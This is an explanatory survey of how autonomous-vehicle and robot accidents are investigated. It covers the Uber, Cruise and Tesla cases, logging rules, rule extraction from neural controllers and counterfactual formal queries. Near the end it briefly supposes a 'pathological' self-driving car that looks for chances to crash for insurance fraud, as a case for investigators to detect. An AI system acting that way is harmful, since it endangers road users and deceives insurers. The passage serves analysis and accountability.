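The changing labels were so harmful because the system stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. Herzberg's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking across the road, but the system kept discarding them. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

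The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the car travelled about 19 metres, and the system gave Vasquez no alert. Preventing the collision would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, and the software did not brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. After the delay, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

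People had chosen to delay braking and to discard positions, so investigators could criticise both choices without understanding the network's weights. But the table does not show why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

Uber and Volvo also used the recorded scene to test alternatives. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. In the simulation, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both results bear on whether a safer design was feasible, but each company ran its own simulation, and Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly.

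Video alone would have been misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward-facing recordings only about two seconds before impact, which might suggest that nobody could have reacted in time. The radar had detected her 3.6 seconds before that, and investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than it appeared in the footage.

The investigation depended heavily on Uber's cooperation. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber's chief of staff for self-driving technology and a Volvo director as members of the group that examined the system. Volvo's control modules had separately recorded between 8 and 15 seconds of data, which matched Uber's figures for the car's movement but contained no labels, so investigators had only Uber's data for the central part of the timeline. Federal law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident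 report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Herzberg's family would have needed to obtain the underlying data another way, but according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with them.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a company, and in 2020 they charged her with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program. An inward-facing camera had recorded her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. This recording of the human operator was therefore probably the most important one in the criminal case. Her lawyer argued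 that Uber shared the blame because it had stopped putting a second employee in the car.

### What an end-to-end controller might have recorded

Uber's system was modular, so its perception software had to pass a label for each detected object to the software that predicted paths, and the recorder could save those labels. An end-to-end controller does not need to produce them. Its log of the same crash might contain camera images, steering and braking commands, and a very large number of unlabeled intermediate values.

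Without readable entries, being able to rerun the controller matters much more. An expert could replay the recorded approach with the bicycle removed, or test the logged state in other ways, and see whether the car brakes.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the taxi's data and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with officials. Cruise (2024) filed the legal review with a California regulator and attached a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis.

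Exponent examined the taxi's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines from both reviews. The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. It sped up as she crossed its lane because a learned prediction module predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Its later predictions were consistent with a collision between her and the other car, but the software checked only whether either of them would cross the taxi's own path. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting her. After that, it braked because something was occupying the space ahead. Braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided her completely, but the taxi sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before impact.

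The taxi moved a second time because its software also mislabelled the collision. The collision detection system classified it as a side impact, although the taxi had run the woman over, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull out of traffic. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Carrier Management (2024) reports that an error about the taxi's own location also contributed. The taxi finally stopped because her body had made a wheel slip, which caused an anomaly in the taxi's motion. The software had not identified that anyone was trapped.

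Exponent reported no hardware or software fault. Koopman infers from this that investigators must also look for situations that a correctly working system cannot handle. His reconstruction is persuasive, but he worked from the published reviews rather than the logs. Cruise had redacted Exponent's analysis to protect confidential business information, leaving some pages almost blank, so outsiders cannot check every step of the analysis.

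There was evidence of the dragging besides the logs. Remote operators connected to the taxi within five seconds, and one later described seeing it already pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. The full 45-second video became available at 2:14 the next morning, but the system didn't notify employees until 6:28, after it had processed all the other data.

According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met federal, state and city officials that day. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". At three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging. Cruise gave the media a version of the video that ended just before the taxi hit the woman. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended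 Cruise's permit for driverless vehicles.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead the regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the officials who said Cruise had withheld information. Smith (2024) also notes that the firm's review documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Even Cruise's office records were incomplete, since a forensic review could not establish which video the company had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles.

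In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded to collisions. Cruise told NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, that with the update the taxi would have stayed where it was. Anyone with the logs and both versions of the software could test this claim by replaying the recorded collision.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Everyone agreed that the data existed in the Cruise case, but the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to find them. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car, which was using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, crashed into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

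Tesla said it did not have key data from a fatal crash. The Washington Post, in *Tesla Said It Didn't Have Key Data in a Fatal Crash. Then a Hacker Found It* (2025), describes how a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer, which indicated that the car had sent Tesla a record of the crash soon afterwards. Tesla then found the record on its servers and denied deliberately hiding it. The plaintiffs could correct Tesla's statement only because the car's computer had survived and someone outside the company knew how to read it. The same recovery may not be possible with a delivery robot that goes back into service the next morning.

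In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

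The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business association, filed a brief on 9 July 2026 opposing what it regards as a new legal duty to adopt non-standard car features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

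### What recording rules require

Before any of these cases reached the courts, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal status data so that investigators could find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. In a modular robot, such a recorder could preserve a sequence of labels like the one from Tempe, but it is harder to say which internal data are relevant in an end-to-end controller. The recorder would allow a replay only if its designers kept the sensor data unaltered and the company archived the exact weights.

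Winfield also led the group that wrote IEEE 7001-2021, the engineering association IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The requirements for investigators cover recording and become stricter at higher levels. The standard is voluntary and does not prescribe one level for every robot, but a city could require a high level for investigators before permitting delivery robots on its pavements. A city that wanted replays would be wise to list the weights, internal state and seeds in the permit.

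UN Regulation No. 157, a binding rule for cars with automated lane-keeping systems, requires a "data storage system for automated driving". This device records when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the type of event, the reason for it where relevant, the date, and the time to within a second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running. The device must have room for at least 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

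These records can establish whether the human or the software was driving, which is the rule's main purpose. They cannot be used to replay the software's decision, because the regulation does not require the device to store camera images, object labels or internal state. In Tempe, the device would probably have recorded that the system was on, that Vasquez took the wheel and that there was a collision. The object's label changed several times in just over a second, so the device's clock would also have been too coarse to follow the changes.

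A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems is meant to cover vehicles that drive themselves in more situations, including vehicles without a driver. The responsible UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote planned for that June. The draft combines data storage with checks on how manufacturers manage safety and monitor vehicles after sale. This should give investigators more evidence than an on-off record, but a duty to store specified data does not require anyone to preserve a controller that someone else can run.

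Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems. A robot maker could arguably comply with a log of errors and emergency stops, even if investigators could not use it to reconstruct any of the robot's movements. The logging duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety legislation. They apply to a delivery robot only if it counts as high-risk.

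Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides differently. An injured person may need the logs well after six months. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the man by the bins would generally have three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. If he first asked for the logs after a year, the company might already have lawfully deleted them, unless it had kept them because of the accident.

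## Can a neural controller be rewritten as rules or as a readable program?

If the delivery company kept everything a replay requires, an expert can repeat the approach to the bins, and the robot will pass too close every time. But a replay does not state the reason for the movement. Rule extraction is an attempt to state it by converting a trained network into rules such as "brake if anything is closer than 8.5 metres", which a judge can read and an expert can test.

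Rewriting a neural controller as rules or a program usually produces a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which its output matches the network's.

### Rules from the weights and rules from queries

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and traced the first rule-extraction method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then faded, possibly because neural networks had become less popular. It has revived in recent years. Surveys still mostly use the classification that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). It groups methods by the form of their rules, how far they look inside the network, whether they need a special kind of network or training, how good the rules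 are, and how much computing the method takes.

In a lawsuit, what the manufacturer has to disclose depends on how much of the network's internals the rule-extraction method uses. "Pedagogical" methods derive rules only from inputs and outputs, so an expert needs a working copy of the network but not its weights. "Decompositional" methods derive a rule for each neuron and then combine these rules, which requires the weights. "Eclectic" methods also analyze the neurons, but produce only rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs.

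AIhub's *TELL* (2025) gives a small example of reading a rule from weights. A neuron has three yes-or-no inputs with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a constant of −2.5, and its answer is positive if the sum is above zero. The first input alone gives 2.5, which is enough. Either of the others alone gives −0.5, but together they give 1.5. The neuron therefore computes exactly "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃". Researchers designed TELL, a network layer, for this kind of conversion, and they had to restrict it to yes-or-no inputs and positive weights. Without such restrictions, the search for rules quickly becomes unmanageable. Duch's *Understanding the data*, an overview of early methods, notes that one 1993 algorithm had to consider every subset of a neuron's inputs, and N inputs have 2ᴺ subsets.

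Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. TREPAN uses the network's outputs and ignores its weights. It first has the network label all the training examples, then picks the question that best separates the labels. For each branch, it invents new examples that fit the answers so far and has the network label them, until it has at least 1,000 examples on which to base the next question. An ordinary tree-learning program cannot generate more labeled examples this way, so it often has to choose its last questions using only a few. TREPAN extends the tree where this could most improve its fidelity to the network, and it stops after at most 15 questions.

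Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four classification tasks:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Recognising DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Recognising protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Predicting party from votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

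The trees were small enough to read and lost at most three percentage points of accuracy. However, these results are 30 years old, the networks had a single hidden layer with no more than 40 neurons, and none of them controlled a robot. TREPAN also generates examples by choosing the value of each input separately. This may produce realistic data for a heart patient, but with pixels it produces visual noise, and a network's response to noise is little guide to how it will behave on a pavement. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) concludes that rule extraction is very hard to scale to complex inputs, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most methods suit only shallow networks.

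### From rules to plain language

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) proposed rule extraction for cars when the technique was still confined to research. Goodall wanted engineers to start with agreed rules, such as protecting vulnerable road users first. Later, a neural network trained on crashes that people had scored would handle situations the rules did not cover. Finally, software would extract rules from the network and express them in ordinary language. Goodall worried that a manufacturer could train a network to favour the car's own occupants, and that outsiders would discover this only from long-term crash statistics. He acknowledged that some decisions would not fit any rule and that some rules would be too complicated to help.

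Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Why did you do that?*, tried something similar on a toy car. They trained a small network on 45,000 invented examples to stop or go based on a traffic light's colour and distance. They then varied the distance in steps of one metre and recorded where the output changed. On red, the network stopped at distances below 60 metres, as intended. On amber, it had learned a slightly different rule from the one its makers specified, stopping between 9 and 78 metres instead of between 10 and 80.

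A second program searched for a short logical formula that fitted these points. It could not handle all three colours at once, so the researchers gave it only the red-light data. The formula it found appears to be right. In their English translation, however, the car goes when a red light is less than 60 metres away and stops when it is farther, which is the reverse of the data printed a page earlier. A court with only the English version would conclude that the car was built to run red lights. Anyone who offers a plain-language rule as evidence should therefore also supply the formula and a few test cases.

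### A braking controller in four patterns

A controller with two hidden neurons, or units, is small enough to translate exactly by hand. Suppose a robot senses its speed v in metres per second and its distance d in metres from the nearest object ahead. Its hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, v − 0.4d)

h₂ = max(0, 10 − d)

and it brakes if h₁ + 2h₂ is greater than 3. A unit is off if its output is zero and on if its output is positive. For any given pattern of on and off, the "max" disappears and only simple arithmetic remains. If both units are on, for example, the robot brakes if v − 0.4d + 2(10 − d) > 3, which simplifies to v > 2.4d − 17.

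| h₁ | h₂ | Situation | The robot brakes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | v ≤ 0.4d and d ≥ 10 | Never |
| On | Off | v > 0.4d and d ≥ 10 | v > 0.4d + 3 |
| Off | On | v ≤ 0.4d and d < 10 | d < 8.5 |
| On | On | v > 0.4d and d < 10 | v > 2.4d − 17 |

We can simplify the table further. Below 8.5 metres, the robot brakes at any speed. From 8.5 up to 10 metres, it brakes if v > 2.4d − 17. At 10 metres or more, it brakes if v > 0.4d + 3.

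These rules have a fidelity of 100 percent, and they make the controller's faults easy to find. The robot brakes for anything within 8.5 metres, even if it is barely moving, so it could never get past a row of bins. At 7.5 metres per second, it starts to brake 11.25 metres before an obstacle and needs a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. If a wet surface limits deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the robot hits the obstacle at about 3.4 metres per second. A court could ask why nobody had worked this out, since an engineer could do so from the rules without running the robot.

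The same procedure works in principle for any network built from such units. Wurm (2025) explains in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that the whole network reduces to a linear formula for all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern. But each additional unit can double the number of patterns, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about a million billion for 50.

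With few inputs, most of these patterns never occur. In the braking example, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in a graph of speed against distance, and n lines divide the graph into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Fifty units would therefore produce at most 1,276 patterns. But every pattern can occur when there are at least as many inputs as units, and a camera image supplies many thousands of inputs. An exact list of rules for an image-based controller would be far too long to read.

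### Decision trees that imitate a robot

Most methods for rewriting robot policies produce only an approximation of the original network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, one of the best-known methods, to obtain controllers whose safety could be proved. VIPER starts from a network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with numerical rewards. This training often also produces estimates of the total reward that will follow each possible action in a given state.

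VIPER then works as follows:

1. The network controls the robot for a number of runs, and VIPER records each state and the action the network chose in it.
2. VIPER gives each state a weight, which is the difference between the reward expected under the network's policy and the reward expected after the worst available action.
3. It draws a training set in which states with large weights appear more often, and a standard program fits a decision tree to that set.
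4. The tree now controls the robot. VIPER records the states that result and adds them to the data, together with the actions the network would have chosen there.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

Because of the weights, the tree's limited number of questions go mostly to states where the wrong action loses a lot of reward. Suppose the robot is on an empty pavement, where braking would lead to a total reward of 98 and driving on to 100, so the weight is 2. In front of a kneeling man, braking would lead to 100 and driving on to 0, so the weight is 100 and VIPER draws this state 50 times as often. The fourth step is needed because the tree makes mistakes that the network does not, and these can take the robot into situations that never came up in the network's own runs.

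Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, a simplified version of it, and cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to balance a pole. In each case, a tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes earned the maximum reward, as the network did. The trees were about a tenth the size of those from an older method without the weights. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires. Bastani and colleagues also used a proof program to check the tree for simplified Pong and found a case in which it would lose. Making the paddle slightly longer solved the problem.

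These tasks were easy even by 2018 standards. The Pong tree worked from a list of positions and speeds, not from the screen image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that later work on readable policies often relies on a neural network to extract such a list of objects from the image. As in a modular robot, the mistake by the bins could then lie in that network, even if the tree is sensible.

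VIPER also works only for a fixed set of actions, such as left, right and stay. To imitate NVIDIA's 2016 car, whose output was a continuous steering value, an engineer would first have to divide that value into intervals. Each question in the tree compares one input with one number, so the tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a series of steps. In the braking example, the rule v > 0.4d + 3 raises the speed threshold by 4 metres per second as the distance grows from 10 to 20 metres. A tree needs ten steps over that range to match this one-line rule to within 0.2 metres per second.

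Whether a person can read a tree of this size depends on what they want to learn from it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* points out that nobody can work through a deep tree in their head, although a computer can always list the conditions that led to a given action. A court may need only that list. In a well-balanced tree with 1,000 nodes, it would contain about nine conditions, which an expert can fit on a single page. A regulator who wants to know how the robot behaves in general would have to read the other branches too.

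### Programs and automata

Short programs can express more than trees because they allow arithmetic and can reuse intermediate results. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma and colleagues defined a small programming language and searched it for programs that acted like a network trained to drive in a racing simulator. The programs drove more smoothly than the network and coped better with unfamiliar tracks, but their lap times were slower. Bastani and colleagues noted at the time that neural networks outperformed such synthesized policies even on cart-pole. People also choose the language, which limits what the explanation can include. If the language has no term for "person on the ground", the program cannot contain a rule about one, even if the network has learned to respond to one.

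A controller with memory responds to past inputs as well as the current one, so rules about the current input alone can't fully describe it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have been converting recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, into finite automata. An automaton can be drawn as a diagram of a limited number of states, with arrows showing which input leads from one to another. A program can build one by running the network, grouping similar internal states and recording how inputs move the network between groups. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul and colleagues reduced the memory of a perfect Pong player to three states.

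An automaton could have helped in Tempe, where Uber's system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A diagram of the automaton would show an arrow back to the starting state for the change from "vehicle" to "other", and an engineer could have noticed it before the crash. Most current VLAs have too little memory for an automaton to be useful.

Language models have made readable robot programs much easier to produce. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang and colleagues at Google had a language model turn an instruction into a short Python program that called ready-made functions for detecting objects and moving a robot arm. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics describes a model that controls a two-armed robot by writing code in a similar way.

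When a language model writes a robot's control program, the robot executes that program, so it is not a surrogate. If the program contains the line "if no person is within two metres, continue", that line is part of what produced the movement, and the decision log should include it. But the program does not explain why the language model chose two metres, and the function that detects people is usually a neural network. A language model can also write a program that describes what an existing controller does, but that program is a surrogate, even if it is easy to read.

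### Why 99 percent fidelity can mislead

A surrogate with a fidelity of 99 percent differs from the network in one decision out of a hundred on average. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that is six decisions a minute. These six may well come in a row, because successive camera images are very similar. The surrogate would then disagree with the network for 0.6 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 90 centimetres.

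Average fidelity also depends on which situations the testers included. If one in 200 test images shows a person on the ground, a surrogate that is wrong about all of those images and right about the rest has a fidelity of 99.5 percent. Accidents tend to happen in unusual situations, for which the surrogate has had few examples, so its errors may be concentrated in the cases an investigator needs to explain.

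Bastani and colleagues prove that counting how often policies disagree with the network can rank a worse policy above a better one. In their example, a policy that always goes left disagrees in only a tiny share of steps, but one of those steps is critical, so the policy earns no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees in a substantial share of steps and still earns almost the maximum reward. Weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses ranks the two correctly. After an accident, the party offering a surrogate should therefore report its fidelity separately for near misses, for people in unusual postures and for the recorded approach itself.

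Even if the surrogate and the network agreed throughout the recorded approach, that would not show that the surrogate is faithful, because two models can give the same output for different reasons. Suppose a surrogate brakes for objects taller than 1.2 metres, while the network brakes when it detects a pair of legs. Both brake for almost every pedestrian, and both fail to brake for a man kneeling behind his shopping bag. The surrogate's rule attributes the failure to his height, but the network would also have missed him standing up if something had hidden his legs. To discover this, an expert has to test both models on the same counterfactual input, such as an image of a man standing behind a low wall.

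Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues observe in *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (2019) that rules for a whole network are often either too crude to be accurate or too complicated to understand. They propose starting with single decisions. A program varies the input slightly, records how the network responds, and derives a rule that holds near the original case, ideally along with the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. It then merges similar rules into more general ones. This suits an accident investigation, which begins with one decision. The approach assumes that the network behaves simply near most cases and that similar cases have similar explanations. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a network without these properties has probably failed to learn anything general. That may be so, but a badly trained network is also more likely to be involved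 in an accident.

### How hard it is to check a rule

An expert who presents an extracted rule should be able to show that it holds for the network. Wurm proved in 2025 that checking this is co-NP-complete for networks made of units like those in the braking example. A false rule is easy to refute once someone has found an input that breaks it, but the time that known methods need to confirm a true rule grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

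One case is enough to disprove the claim that the braking controller always brakes within 9 metres. When the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second at a distance of 8.8 metres, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1.2 and the total is only 2.4, so the controller does not brake. To confirm that it always brakes within 8.5 metres, we had to check every pattern that can occur there. In a dispute, this favours whoever challenges a rule, since a single image from the robot's own log may be enough to disprove it.

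The usual case is easier than the worst case, though. In the braking example, we can prove a slightly weaker rule without looking at any patterns. If d is 8 or less, h₂ is at least 2, so the total is at least 4 and the robot brakes at any speed. In 1995, Thrun used ranges of values in much this way in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, and Craven and Shavlik report that his method could verify rules. Wurm's claim that nobody had attempted this before is therefore doubtful, although the proofs about its difficulty do not depend on that claim. Modern solvers, which search systematically for violations, can settle many such questions for small networks.

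Wurm also examined whole sets of rules. "Brake for anything within 8 metres" and "never brake below 1 metre per second" both seem reasonable, but they contradict each other when a robot moving slower than 1 metre per second comes within 8 metres of a wall. For most kinds of rules, checking whether a set contains contradictions or whether it determines an output for every input is at least as hard as checking one rule against a network.

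Another of Wurm's theorems concerns controllers whose output is a number, such as a braking force. A rule for such a controller might be "if the distance is between 5 and 6 metres, the force is between 2 and 3 units". No finite list of these rules can completely determine the controller's behaviour, unless its output never changes, because someone could always alter the network slightly without breaking any of them. The theorem does not cover yes-or-no decisions, so it does not affect the braking rules above. It also covers only rules that state separate conditions for the input and the output, so a formula that calculates the force from speed and distance avoids the problem. This is a good reason for experts to give courts formulas as well as ranges.

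### Deploying the readable model

Because surrogates are hard to trust, manufacturers could instead use a readable model as the controller. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the people affected cannot tell which ones. Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate. For example, she cites a model of three short rules, based mainly on age and criminal record, that predicts rearrest about as well as a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

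VIPER's results support her view for simple control tasks. The trees earned as much reward as the networks, and Bastani and colleagues meant them to replace the networks. Once a tree controls the robot, its fidelity to the old network no longer matters, because the path through the tree is how the robot reached its decision. TREPAN's results are less favourable, because the network was more accurate than the extracted tree on all four tasks. Trees that a standard program learned directly from the data did worse still, with only 71 percent accuracy on heart disease. Methods for learning trees have improved since then, so these results are weak evidence about what is possible today.

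Paçacı and colleagues mention two other defenses of black boxes, that opaque models can be valuable intellectual property and that readable ones can cost more to build. Both are weak when the machine can injure strangers. A company's interest in secrecy does not justify putting pedestrians at risk. Cost is relevant to whether a safer design was feasible, but the manufacturer would have to show that a readable model would have cost substantially more.

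A more serious difficulty is that robots have to interpret images. Rudin's best examples use inputs that already mean something, such as a person's age, but a pixel means nothing by itself. She points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data. A robot with such a classifier might report that it classed the man as a bin because his back resembled a particular bin. This would help an investigator, although a neural network still computes the resemblance. For a robot that has to follow spoken instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen, no readable controller performs nearly as well as a VLA.

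Her argument is also addressed to designers. An investigator has to explain the controller that was running at the time, even if the company should have chosen another. A claimant can still use the argument. If a readable controller would have done the delivery robot's job equally well, the claimant can present it as a feasible alternative design and use its rules to show that it would have stopped.

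Manufacturers can also combine the two by using written rules to limit what the network may do, as Goodall suggested in 2014. The delivery robot could have a rule that it must stay at least one metre away from any object its distance sensors detect at ground level, whatever the network has classed the object as. The rule would have protected the man even though the network classed him as a bin, and the log would show whether the rule had taken effect. However, a robot with this rule could not use a narrow pavement when bins are out for collection.

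## Can an investigator question the controller by formal logic?

Extracted rules are easy to read, but an expert always has to show that they match the network. An investigator can avoid this problem by proving the answers to specific questions about the controller itself. For the robot by the bins, one such question is whether it would have slowed down for the same object at any other speed. The answer concerns the robot's own software, so the other side cannot object that it comes from an inaccurate surrogate.

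An investigator can also replay the accident with an altered input, but this shows only how the controller responds to that one input. A proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody thought to test.

### How a computer proves an answer

A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a list of conditions and looks for values that meet all of them. If x has to be a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5, the solver returns 4. If x also has to be odd, the solver reports that no solution exists. That result is a proof, because the solver has ruled out every possibility by deduction. To prove that a robot always brakes in some situation, an investigator asks the solver for a case in which the robot does not brake. Solvers that also handle arithmetic are called SMT solvers, short for satisfiability modulo theories.

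Symbolic execution turns a program into conditions that a solver can work with. It runs the program with letters in place of numbers. At each branch, such as "if the speed is above 2", it follows both paths and records the condition for each. It drops any path whose conditions contradict each other.

The two-unit braking controller from the discussion of rule extraction is small enough to show both techniques. It computes h₁ = max(0, v − 0.4d) and h₂ = max(0, 10 − d) from the robot's speed v and distance d, and brakes if h₁ + 2h₂ > 3. Suppose the log records a speed of 6 metres per second, a distance of 12 metres and no braking. An investigator asks whether the robot would have braked at every distance from 9 to 11 metres. At this speed, the first unit is on throughout that range, so symbolic execution drops the two of the four on/off patterns in which it is off. The solver then searches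 for a distance at which the robot does not brake. It finds 10 metres, where h₁ + 2h₂ is only 2, so the answer is no, with 10 metres as a counterexample. If the investigator asks instead whether the robot would have braked for at least one distance in the range, the answer is yes, because the sum is 4.4 at 9 metres.

### Putting the controller on the witness stand

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, applied these techniques to accidents. Their tool, soid, starts from the decision log, which it rewrites as equations. In their main example, part of the log reads

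agent1_pos_x = 1.376 and agent1_signal = RIGHT

where "agent1" is another car. A factual query asks what the controller did in exactly this situation, for instance whether it decided to move. The log already shows that the car moved, but the query can confirm that this was the software's decision and not, say, a brake failure.

For a counterfactual query, the investigator changes one or more equations. Replacing 1.376 with 1.250 describes a single alternative, while 1.0 ≤ agent1_pos_x ≤ 1.5 describes a whole family of them. A "might" query asks whether the controller would act in a stated way in at least one member of the family, and a "would" query asks whether it would do so in all of them. For a "would" query, soid has to prove

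(φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β

Here φ describes the family, F the original situation, Π everything the program can do in the family, and β the behaviour in question. The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if … then". The solver searches for values that make the statement false. For a "might" query, it searches for values that satisfy φ, ¬F, Π and β together. The ¬F excludes the accident itself from the alternatives.

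The investigator can change the situation at the chosen moment, even in ways that could not physically have come about. The surroundings then stay frozen until the controller has decided. This means soid doesn't need a model of how pedestrians or other drivers behave, which the parties could dispute at length. However, soid can prove only what the car would have decided, not whether a collision would have followed.

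Judson and colleagues call the procedure a CLEAR loop, for "counterfactual-guided logic exploration and abstraction refinement". The investigator picks a moment and asks a question. The solver returns an answer, with an example if it has found one. The investigator adds the result to a list of proven facts and uses it to choose the next question. The loop resembles an established method for checking software, which refines the questions automatically until it has proved or disproved a fixed requirement. Judson and colleagues left the questions to a person because legal standards such as reasonable care are not written as requirements that a computer can check. The investigator also decides when to stop and who is to blame.

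Few lawyers can write formulas. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues' *soid* (2024), a paper on the tool itself, describes an interface in which the user picks the moment with a slider and the changes from menus.

### Three cars and one crash

The main test was a simulated crash at an intersection. A self-driving car without the right of way detects that another car is signalling a right turn, and pulls out. The other car goes straight, and the two collide. The self-driving car is at fault, but how serious the fault is depends on why it pulled out. A reasonable car relies on the signal, as human drivers often do. An impatient car would have pulled out even without the signal. A pathological car looks for opportunities to crash, perhaps to commit insurance fraud.

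As Judson and colleagues point out, the reasonable and the pathological car could come with the same explanation in words, namely that moving was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. They propose two queries to tell the cars apart:

| Car | Might it have stayed put if the other car's signal had been different? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
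|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
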